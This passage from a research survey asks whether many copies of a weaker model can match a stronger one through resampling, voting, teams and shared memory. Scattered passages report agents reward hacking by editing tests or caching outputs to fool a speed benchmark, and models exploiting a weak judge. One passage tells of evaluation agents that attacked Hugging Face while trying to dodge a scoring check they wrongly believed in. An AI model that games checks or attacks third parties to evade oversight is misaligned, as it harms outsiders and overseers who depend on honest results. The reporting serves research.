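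*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives a general condition under which a weaker model cannot catch up with a stronger one by resampling. No number of attempts is enough if the stronger model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the weaker model's accuracy among answers that pass the verifier. The paper tests this on two sets of short programming tasks, with the original tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made. One faulty program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

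More attempts can even make the result worse if wrong answers do enough harm. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B. They assume that 58 per cent of tasks are easy, with an 87 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13 per cent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. A program that passes is then correct 96 per cent of the time on an easy task but only 37 per cent of the time on a hard one. After a single rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42 to 83 per cent. Most programs that pass on later attempts therefore belong to hard tasks, where most passes are wrong. In their experiments with four Llama and Code Llama models, if a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the user should stop after at most five attempts,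 even if computation is free.

This ceiling depends on the verifier as well as the model, and better tests would raise it. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. A group of copies could spend part of its budget writing more tests, though tests written by the same model might miss the same cases. Stroebl and colleagues also did not try letting models improve a program after it had passed.

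Tests in real software are often weak enough for this to matter. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites a study by Rajan in which the tests for 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark related to SWE-bench Lite, accepted an incorrect patch. Tests that reject correct answers are less serious, because the group can usually make up for them with more attempts. Brown and colleagues found such tests for 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they checked.

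### Scores that contain errors

Graded scores have a similar problem, because the attempt with the highest score may rank first only because of a measurement error. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Choosing the highest score then improves true quality by only about 71 per cent as much as it would with a perfect scorer. Closing a gap of three standard deviations takes about 50,000 copies instead of 450. If the scorer sometimes makes very large errors, adding more attempts also makes it more likely that the chosen one was scored far too high, and true quality can fall as the score rises.

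*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this in robot control, where an imperfect scorer chose among possible actions. On one group of safety tasks, the robot completed 82 per cent safely when the scorer chose from 30 actions, and 70 per cent when it chose from 75. The paper singled out that group because the effect was strong there. Over all 60 cases, safe completion rose slightly, from 43.8 per cent with one action to 47.0 per cent with 75.

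Agents can also get a high score by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found little reward hacking when a model chose the most promising of several actions at each step. A judge labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, and the rate did not grow with more selection. But the model chose actions by apparent progress, not by the final tests, so this method favored cheating less than keeping the highest-scoring of 2,000 finished attempts would.

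### Tasks with and without a cheap check

Best-of-N works best in formal mathematics, where one correct proof among a million attempts is enough because a proof checker can pick it out. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. In Wang and colleagues' proof task, agents could not change the statements, and the checker also traced each proof back to make sure it didn't rely on an unfinished one.

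Measured speed is nearly as good, since a computer can time a program and compare its output with a reference. But an earlier version of one of the researchers' speed tests let agents cache an output instead of recomputing it. The test now refills the inputs and checks the output on every timed call, and they excluded runs in which agents found known exploits.

In medicine, most of science, strategy and policy, no program can check an answer in seconds, so another model usually has to judge it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive judge, agreed with a panel of reference judges 76 to 82 per cent of the time on medical and scientific questions. When the researchers trained a model to score well with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge reduced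 the problem but didn't remove it. Training exploits a judge's weaknesses more than choosing among finished answers does, but choosing exploits the same weaknesses when *N* is large enough.

Brown and colleagues measured how much accuracy a group of copies can lose without a good verifier. On a set of mathematics problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved in at least one attempt rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. When one answer had to be chosen by majority vote or by a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, because these methods often failed to pick out a correct answer when there was one.

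For open-ended work, combining attempts may be more useful than choosing one. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had an additional agent write the final answer with access to the full records of several parallel attempts. On two tasks that required long research reports, this method beat the other ways of combining attempts by up to 10.3 percentage points, and the extra step used no more compute than one further attempt. The additional agent can use a fact that only one attempt found, but it still has to judge which of the conflicting claims is true.

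## Do copies of one model share the same mistakes?

When no verifier can pick out the best attempt, a group of copies can vote on an answer or average their estimates. Both methods depend on the copies making different mistakes, which cancel out. If the copies all make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong answer, and a larger group only makes the agreement look more convincing.

The mathematical case for voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. As summarised in *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, provided that each voter does better than chance and their errors are independent. If independent voters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time with three voters, 92 per cent with eleven, and more than 99.99 per cent with 101.

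Copies seem to meet the independence condition, because each makes its own random draws. But the theorem also needs each voter to be right more than half the time on the question at hand, not just on average. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, a large enough vote gets all 100 right. A model that always gets the same 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong has the same average accuracy, but a million copies of it would still score 70. Voting lowers accuracy on a question that a model gets right 40 per cent of the time, since a majority of 101 copies would be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

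Voting can tolerate more mistakes when a question has many possible answers. The wrong votes may be spread across different answers, and the right answer then only needs to be the most common one.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how much shared error reduces the value of a group. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ across a set of questions, the average of *N* members is as accurate as the average of

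$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0, thirty copies count as thirty. With ρ = 0.5 they count as 1.9, and no group of any size counts as more than two, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured ρ on Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder that differs from copy to copy and is the only part that averaging cancels.

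Once the shared part of the error was removed, what remained was practically uncorrelated between copies, so on any one question the copies behaved independently. But the shared part made up about 91 per cent of the variation in error. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and a million copies would also be equivalent to 1.10. Averaging thirty answers reduced error by 1.7 per cent for the median model, compared with a single answer, and by 5.4 per cent at most. If the copies' errors had been just as large but equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, averaging would have reduced error by 74 to 79 per cent.

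Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty models that differed this much would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Even models from different developers erred in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the shared error.

The 0.906 figure applies to these questions and these models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning. On a small set of questions about how many objects a container holds, correlations were lower, and averaging reduced one model's error by 22 per cent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one strong model on a hard multiple-choice test, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In both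 studies, copies were much more alike than different models, but how much a group gains depends on the task.

### The limit of an unlimited vote

Shared error also limits how accurate a vote can become. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the limit for yes-or-no questions. They assumed that each voter has a hidden score on each question and answers correctly if the score is high enough. Part of the score is common to all voters and reflects how hard the question is for them. The rest varies randomly between voters. Adding voters averages out the random parts but doesn't change the common part, so the majority stays wrong on some questions.

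If α is the error rate of a single voter and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, an unlimited vote is still wrong on this share of questions:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula gives these error rates for an unlimited vote:

| Error rate of one copy | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
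|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 11.7% | 17.3% |
| 30% | 12.0% | 22.9% | 27.9% |

With an error rate of 30 per cent and ρ = 0.5, voting can reduce the error rate to about 23 per cent at best. No number of copies could then match a stronger model that errs on 20 per cent of the questions, unless the copies do something other than vote.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between models' hidden scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between their right-or-wrong marks. On one set of mathematics problems, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between different models' marks and 0.78 between their hidden scores. Using the correlation between marks would therefore underestimate the floor. For 12 models that answered medical exam questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated hidden-score correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a developer's family of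 models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Copies of a single model are presumably at least as alike as two models from one family, which would put them near the right-hand column of the table.

### Problems that every model gets wrong

Chen also tested how often a whole pool of models fails together, by giving 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open models. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. The best single model solved 83.6 per cent. A method that picks one of the models' answers to each problem could have solved at most 94.8 per cent, even if it always knew which model to trust. That limit doesn't apply to a team that combines partial work into a new answer.

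From correlations between pairs of models, Chen predicted that all the models would fail together on about 2 per cent of the problems. The true share was more than twice that. He attributes the difference to problems that are hard for every model at once, which pairwise correlations do not fully capture. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, though he found a similar excess in competitive programming. If copies of one model also share such blind spots, the figures for them in the table above are too optimistic.

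Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that models share. On graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, Chen found no question that all the models got wrong. When he removed the options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. With four options and dozens of models, some model will usually guess right. Real research problems rarely come with a list of options, so multiple-choice results probably overstate how often one model succeeds where others fail.

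A vote can also discard a right answer that one member has found. Bugaud combined 17 models that answer questions about images and calculated that they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 2.5 per cent of the questions in his main test, the best model was right and the vote was wrong. Five of the 17 models came from one family, so their shared errors counted five times. When he gave each family one vote, accuracy on those questions rose from zero to 26 per cent. This remedy can't help a group of copies of one model, because the whole group is one family.

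### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better against careless slips than against missing knowledge. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction from earlier studies. A slip tends to differ from one attempt to the next, so the other attempts can outvote it, while a missing fact leads to the same failure every time. The paper reports no experiments of its own and gives no way to predict which kind of error a task will produce. But the distinction would explain why a majority vote over several attempts raised a model's score on school mathematics by 17.9 points in a 2023 experiment the paper cites, while averaging hardly improved the Fermi estimates.

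The most impressive result for voting copies comes from a task in which nearly all errors are slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models asked for the whole solution at once almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

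Meyerson and colleagues used new copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, for each move. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. Several copies answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The software then passed the winning position to the next group of copies. It also discarded any reply that was very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the copy's reasoning had gone wrong.

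If a single copy is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If a copy makes one error in 1,000 moves, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly without voting. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of an error falls to about one in a billion per move, and the copies complete all million moves correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. In the experiment, the copies completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

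The calculation assumes that copies rarely make the same error on the same move. In a trial that ran 10,000 positions twice, no position had an error in both runs. In the full solution, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent, mainly when the researchers counted replies that the filter would have discarded. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The copies therefore shared a few errors even on this simple task, and discarding confused replies may have been essential.

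The main limitation is that the researchers explained the solution strategy in every prompt, to separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to think of one. The puzzle also divides naturally into single moves, and they leave open how to find a good division automatically. The comparison with reasoning models excluded tools, although a short computer program solves the puzzle exactly.

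The result matters most if the prohibited model's advantage is reliability. If it makes fewer slips over a long procedure, copies of the permitted model that check every step could remove that advantage. Voting on steps doesn't help if the prohibited model is better because it produces plans that the permitted model wouldn't, since no copy would propose the right steps.

### Whether discussion corrects shared errors

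Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether copies that exchange answers notice mistakes that a vote would miss. They showed each copy the others' estimates and let it revise its own twice. In groups of five, disagreement fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error hardly changed. After the discussion, the group's estimate was only 2.1 per cent more accurate than a single copy's first answer, although the group had produced fifteen answers. Copies that reread only their own earlier answers improved at least as much, and their answers moved further apart. Seeing other copies' answers therefore increased agreement without adding accuracy, so the agreement was not a reason to be more confident in the estimate.

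Discussion helps more when the copies know different things. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent only a small piece of a country's flag. The agents then told one another which country they thought it was. A piece with a blue stripe next to a white one may identify France, while a piece with only red and white could also come from Peru's flag. In the main experiment, all the agents were copies of GPT-4o and talked in pairs. On average, talking made their answers more accurate than their first guesses, because an agent with an informative piece could help the others.

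Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Larger groups did so less often, but they more often split between the right country and another with a similar flag. In one example, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 agents split between France and Peru.

Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the change to which pieces a group contains. Suppose 20 per cent of pieces clearly show the right country and 3 per cent strongly suggest a rival. A group of four has a 41 per cent chance of containing no agent with clear evidence for the right country, so a chance guess can spread unopposed. With 16 agents that chance falls to 3 per cent, and there is still a 61 per cent chance that nobody holds misleading evidence. A group of 64 almost certainly contains clear evidence, but it also has an 86 per cent chance of containing misleading evidence. Agents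 with either kind rarely change their minds, and each side keeps persuading the undecided. In the researchers' mathematical model, this alone doesn't produce the fall in average accuracy, which also depends on how undecided agents interpret what they hear.

The number 16 comes from one game and one model, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against using it to draw conclusions about agents in real use. They also consider a split less dangerous than a false consensus, because one side still has the right answer. An orchestrator could notice a split and look for evidence to settle it, but when the whole group agrees, there is no sign that anything is wrong.

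A false belief can also spread among real agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the investigation that Pavlova and Tanaka cite, a few agents had wrongly concluded from a research paper that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread through a shared message board, and the agents' efforts to avoid the nonexistent check helped motivate the attack.

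Copies can also fail to coordinate when they need to act differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found, across about 53,000 simple games, that knowing the other player was a copy of the same model could help when both had to make the same choice. But when they had to make different choices, copies tended to make the same one, because they had the same information and reasoned in the same way. Two copies looking for a bug might likewise both start with the same file. An orchestrator can prevent this by giving each copy its own part of the search.

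### What varied prompts and mixed models recover

The simplest way to make copies differ is to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. The spread of answers grew more than fourfold, but the answers still centred on the same wrong estimate, so the error of a group of ten changed by about 1 per cent at most.

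When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five agents a different template for breaking an estimate into parts, the group's error fell by 4.6 per cent, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods they had tried. Telling agents to list the factors and leave the multiplication to a calculator made the estimates much worse, because the agents had chosen the wrong factors.

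Instructions about how to treat other agents' reports mattered more in the Flag Game. When every agent could see all the reports, prompts encouraging agents to take them into account raised accuracy from 54 to 81 per cent. When agents talked in pairs, too much encouragement made them repeat one another's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its own clear evidence as contrary messages accumulated, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did not.

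Mixing models gave the most consistent gains, though they were modest. On the Fermi problems, groups of five different models of similar accuracy, with one answer from each, had 6.6 per cent less error than groups of five copies of one of those models had on average. In Chen's comparison, answers from three different models of similar accuracy scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than three samples from his best model. In the Flag Game, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 beat teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on their own but made different kinds of mistakes.

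The gains from mixing different models depend on the models being about equally good. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a group of copies of the most accurate model. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal ability. On hard questions, a trio's majority vote scored on average 10 points below its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Under a limit on training, mixing would therefore help most if several developers already had permitted models of nearly the same strength.

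## What does dividing work among many agents cost?

With best-of-N and voting, every copy works on the same question. A team can instead divide a task so that each agent does a different part, as the copies did with the 300-page contract. This lets the team take on work that is too long for one agent. But the agents then have to explain the parts to each other and combine the results. Coordination overhead is the time and tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) that this takes, plus the information lost in the process.

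### Orchestrators, workers and merging

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a simple team of the usual kind. An orchestrator, which they call the lead, reads the whole task and starts each worker with a written description of one part. The worker sees that description but not the full task or the other workers' conversations. When it finishes, it reports to the lead, which merges the results or assigns more work.

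One reason to divide work among agents is to keep each worker's context small. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the teams of agents built at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Lin argues that a single agent drifts on a long task because it has to hold both the overall goal and the current detail in its context. Cursor's teams assign planning and coding to separate agents, called planners and workers. A planner can pass part of the job to another planner, so the team grows into a tree. Lin suspects that these teams gain more from using context efficiently than from working in parallel. That would fit the finding that a growing record of earlier work interferes with an agent's reasoning.

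### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor tested its design by having teams of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents received the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know about this test.

In an earlier version of the software, two planners working on this task would design the same component without knowing of each other, or would keep reversing each other's changes. Workers constantly edited the same files, and when their edits conflicted, they tended to overwrite the other agent's work or abandon their own. With Grok 4.5 in every role, the earlier version accumulated more than 70,000 of these merge conflicts in under two hours, and Cursor stopped the run. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, had 7,771 conflicts. The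 program had grown to 54 packages, three of which did the same job of handling SQL, the language of database queries.

In the new version, planners had to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decided the same question. They recorded the decisions in shared documents. A neutral agent resolved merge conflicts, and workers could flag files that had grown too large for another agent to split. With the same model, the new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and its program had nine packages.

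After four hours, the new teams passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, compared with 11 to 77 per cent for the old ones. All the new teams eventually passed every test. Their programs were also much shorter. In one pair of runs that both reached 100 per cent, the old team's program had 64,305 lines of code and the new team's had 9,908.

Only two of the four configurations were teams of copies, one using GPT-5.5 throughout and the other Grok 4.5. The other two used a stronger model (Opus 4.8 or Fable 5) as the planner and a cheaper one, Composer 2.5, for the workers. Mixing models reduced the cost of the workers from $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run to $411 in the run that Opus 4.8 planned.

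This is a company's account of its own product, and it compares two versions of a team rather than comparing a team with a single agent. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, but it graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. The experiment does show how much a team's organisation can matter when the models stay the same.

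### Amdahl's and Brooks's laws

Even a perfectly organised team can't divide every part of a task. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, including five hours of design work that has to come first and that only one agent can do. Nineteen agents can share the other 95 hours and finish in ten hours altogether, which is ten times faster. With 950 agents the project still takes 5.1 hours, and no number of agents can finish it in less than five. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the speed-up from *N* workers when a share *s* of the work is serial, meaning that nobody can do it in parallel:

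$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{N}}$$

As *N* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*s*, so a serial share of 5 per cent caps it at 20 times and a share of 50 per cent at two times.

The law describes a task of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares it with Gustafson's law (1988), which describes using extra workers to do more in the same time. A team that can't design a database any faster might still build it with more features or test it more thoroughly.

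Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had twenty small programming jobs, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6 times on the most parallel tasks, 1.7 on the mixed ones and 1.2 on the most serial. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the measured speed-ups followed this order and mostly stayed below the limit on the parallel tasks. On the serial tasks, these teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. When agents chose their own jobs, the median team was slower than one agent, partly because agents overwrote each other's files.

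Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent on communication. Frederick Brooks discussed this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may need to communicate. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

An orchestrator reduces the number of links, because each worker communicates only with it. A thousand agents then have 999 links, but all of them lead to the orchestrator. If each worker sends a 500-token report, the orchestrator has to read about half a million tokens. Adding layers of managers solves that problem, but every layer summarises what it receives and can leave out an important detail, such as a changed definition on page 4 of a contract.

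To find the most efficient team size in web development, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave teams of 1 to 32 agents eight jobs, such as building an online shop or a library system, and counted the tokens they used. As teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell, reached its lowest point at about eight agents for most jobs, and then rose.

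If coordination used no tokens, the team's total would stay the same however many agents shared the job, and tokens per agent would keep falling as teams grew. Instead the total rose with team size, and beyond about eight agents it rose faster than the number of agents. Coordination therefore used many tokens in this set-up. Tokens per agent don't measure how good the software was or how long it took, so the result doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

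### One agent or several on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of agent teams with single agents. It covers six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either one agent worked alone or a small team worked in one of four arrangements. In the independent arrangement, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the other two, agents debated with each other, with or without an orchestrator.

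The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much two of the team arrangements changed it. The changes are relative, so +80.8 per cent on the financial tasks means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
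| Using a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the company's operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, mostly consist of a few steps in a fixed order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

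Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the agents' working records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. When the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error growth no longer had a significant separate effect on performance. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures therefore exaggerate the difference between the teams, but the results do support having someone check the work, since centralised teams did better than independent ones on five of the six sets.

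Teams rarely helped where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94 per cent of the cases used to check it, all from the software and command-line tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help, as the command-line tasks show.

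The most important condition was that teams and single agents had the same token budget, about 4,800 per attempt on average, which is only a few pages of text. A team's messages counted against this budget, so its members had fewer tokens left for thinking. This is a fair test for a user who wants the most from a fixed amount of computation, but we can learn little from it about the any-cost standard, under which a government could give every agent in the team as many tokens as the single agent had.

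### Information that no agent has in full

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents work together when each holds only part of the information. They divided the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 copies of an open model and let the copies exchange messages or share files. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest of many numbers, each agent could work on its own share and report one result. In the harder problems, agents depended mainly on their neighbours' results. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any agent might need information from any other. For comparison, the researchers also gave all the data to a single copy.

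With 50 agents, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate was 46 per cent lower than a single copy's on the easiest problems. It was 80 per cent lower at the second level, falling from 30 to 6 per cent, and at the hardest level it fell from 26.7 per cent to zero. Even with two agents, the success rate was between 15 and 49 per cent lower. The single copy's own success rate fell as the amount of data grew, so the inputs were long enough to cause one agent trouble, but dividing them among agents lowered the success rate further.

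The agents usually communicated in a sensible pattern. For instance, when they had to find a maximum, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent without being told to. They failed more often at using the information they received. Some answered too early. In one group of 100, an agent that had heard from only 28 others submitted 208 when the answer was 114. Another group of 100 produced twelve different answers to one problem. Other agents collected all the data but got the final sum wrong.

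The scoring required every agent to report the complete answer, while a real team needs only one correct result. A short program could also solve any of these problems exactly, so nobody would assign them to 50 language models. But combining scattered information is also difficult in work that no short program can do, such as reviewing a long contract or planning a large piece of software.

### Paying more for a better result

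Samway and colleagues did not hold the budget fixed, and their teams did better than single agents. They tested GPT-5.6 models on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents receive a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and have to write a program that behaves the same way. A team made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models they used, scored higher than Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much. The teams also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long as the single agent. They gained less on harder tasks than on easier ones, which makes it less likely that copies would meet the hardest-problems standard.

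The team's results depended heavily on which work the lead delegated. When workers only explored the program and planned, while the lead wrote and tested the code itself, the team scored as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Adding more planning workers kept improving the score. Adding more workers to write or test code stopped helping beyond four, because extra programmers split the code into more files for the lead to fit together and extra testers found little new. The best division depends on the task. On another benchmark, where agents received the outline of the code in advance, delegating the coding helped most.

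Cheap workers also helped with planning. When Sol led a team of planners from the much cheaper Luna model, the team achieved 47.5 per cent of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. Cursor's cheap workers wrote nearly everything successfully, perhaps because SQLite's manual describes what the program should do, while ProgramBench's agents had to find out much of this by experiment. Luna may also be a weaker programmer than Composer 2.5.

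In both experiments, however, the strongest model made the main design decisions. A team of permitted copies has no stronger model to do this, so the savings from mixed teams aren't evidence that copies of a weak model could organise themselves equally well.

### Which losses can shrink

Some of these losses come from the task and would remain even if every agent cooperated perfectly. Steps that depend on each other have to happen in order, and someone has to bring scattered information together before anyone can use it. Explaining a task of three short steps to another agent may take longer than doing it.

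Poor organisation causes other losses, which people can reduce without a better model. Cursor cut merge conflicts by more than 98 per cent with the same model. Samway and colleagues found that a lead agent that could keep working while its workers ran often acted on partial results or finished before they did. It scored about six points lower than a lead that had to wait, but the gap closed when it was told to collect every report first.

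It is less clear how far better organisation can make up for a model's own weaknesses, such as answering before it has enough information. Diyi Yang, who co-wrote the study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs. She blames a lack of social intelligence rather than coding skill. If she is right, training models to work together might help more than redesigning the team, though a rule limiting training might forbid even small amounts of additional training. A team's design also has to suit the model. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite test, but the agents running it went into runaway spirals that the other models had not produced, and Cursor had no time to adjust the instructions.

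## When do agents that share their findings beat the same number working alone?

Agents can avoid most of the drawbacks of dividing a task if each one attempts the whole task, as in best-of-*N*, but also reads and builds on what the others have found. The remaining drawbacks are the time spent reading and the risk that all the agents copy the same idea.

### How a shared memory works

A shared memory can be as simple as a folder of text files. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave each team of agents such a folder, with no orchestrator and no assigned roles. All the agents in a team were copies of one model with the same tools and instructions. Each agent had its own context and a private folder for drafts.

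Each agent first claimed a number by trying to create a folder for slot 0, then slot 1 and so on until it succeeded. The operating system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents could claim the same number. The agent then wrote its planned approach in its folder and read the others' plans. It had to pick a different approach if an agent with a lower number had already chosen the same one.

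From then on, the agent repeatedly changed something, scored the result and recorded the score on a shared board. It posted notable findings, with evidence, to a shared log and listed failed ideas in a separate file. Every agent could read all of this at any time.

The instructions also limited copying. An agent had to keep its own approach until another approach clearly beat it on a measured and reproduced result, its own reached a dead end, or the run was nearly over. An agent that copied still had to keep one real difference, such as a parameter. After three attempts without improvement, an agent had to switch to a different kind of approach that no other active agent was using. The software enforced only the numbering, so agents could ignore the other rules.

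Although the copies had identical weights, they exchanged only ordinary text, and every note an agent read took up space in its context.

### Five agents against thirty-three

Park and colleagues first tested their teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid-based puzzle games. An agent receives no instructions and must work out the rules, the goal and the effect of each control by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and what an agent learns on one level helps on the next. The researchers used the 25 public games and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that rarely completes any of them. GPT-6 Astra, which now solves the benchmark easily, would have left no room to measure an effect.

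Teams of five completed 8.0 per cent of the games on average, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five independent agents. It took 33 independent agents to match the teams' rate. Teams of three completed 4.6 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the best of three, and it took 13 independent agents to match them.

All the completed games came from four of the 25. The table's figures for 33 agents follow from the number of successful solo trials.

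| Game | Successful solo trials (of 64) | Best of 5 alone | Best of 33 alone | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| FT09 | 6 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| AR25 | 1 | 8% | 52% | 20% |
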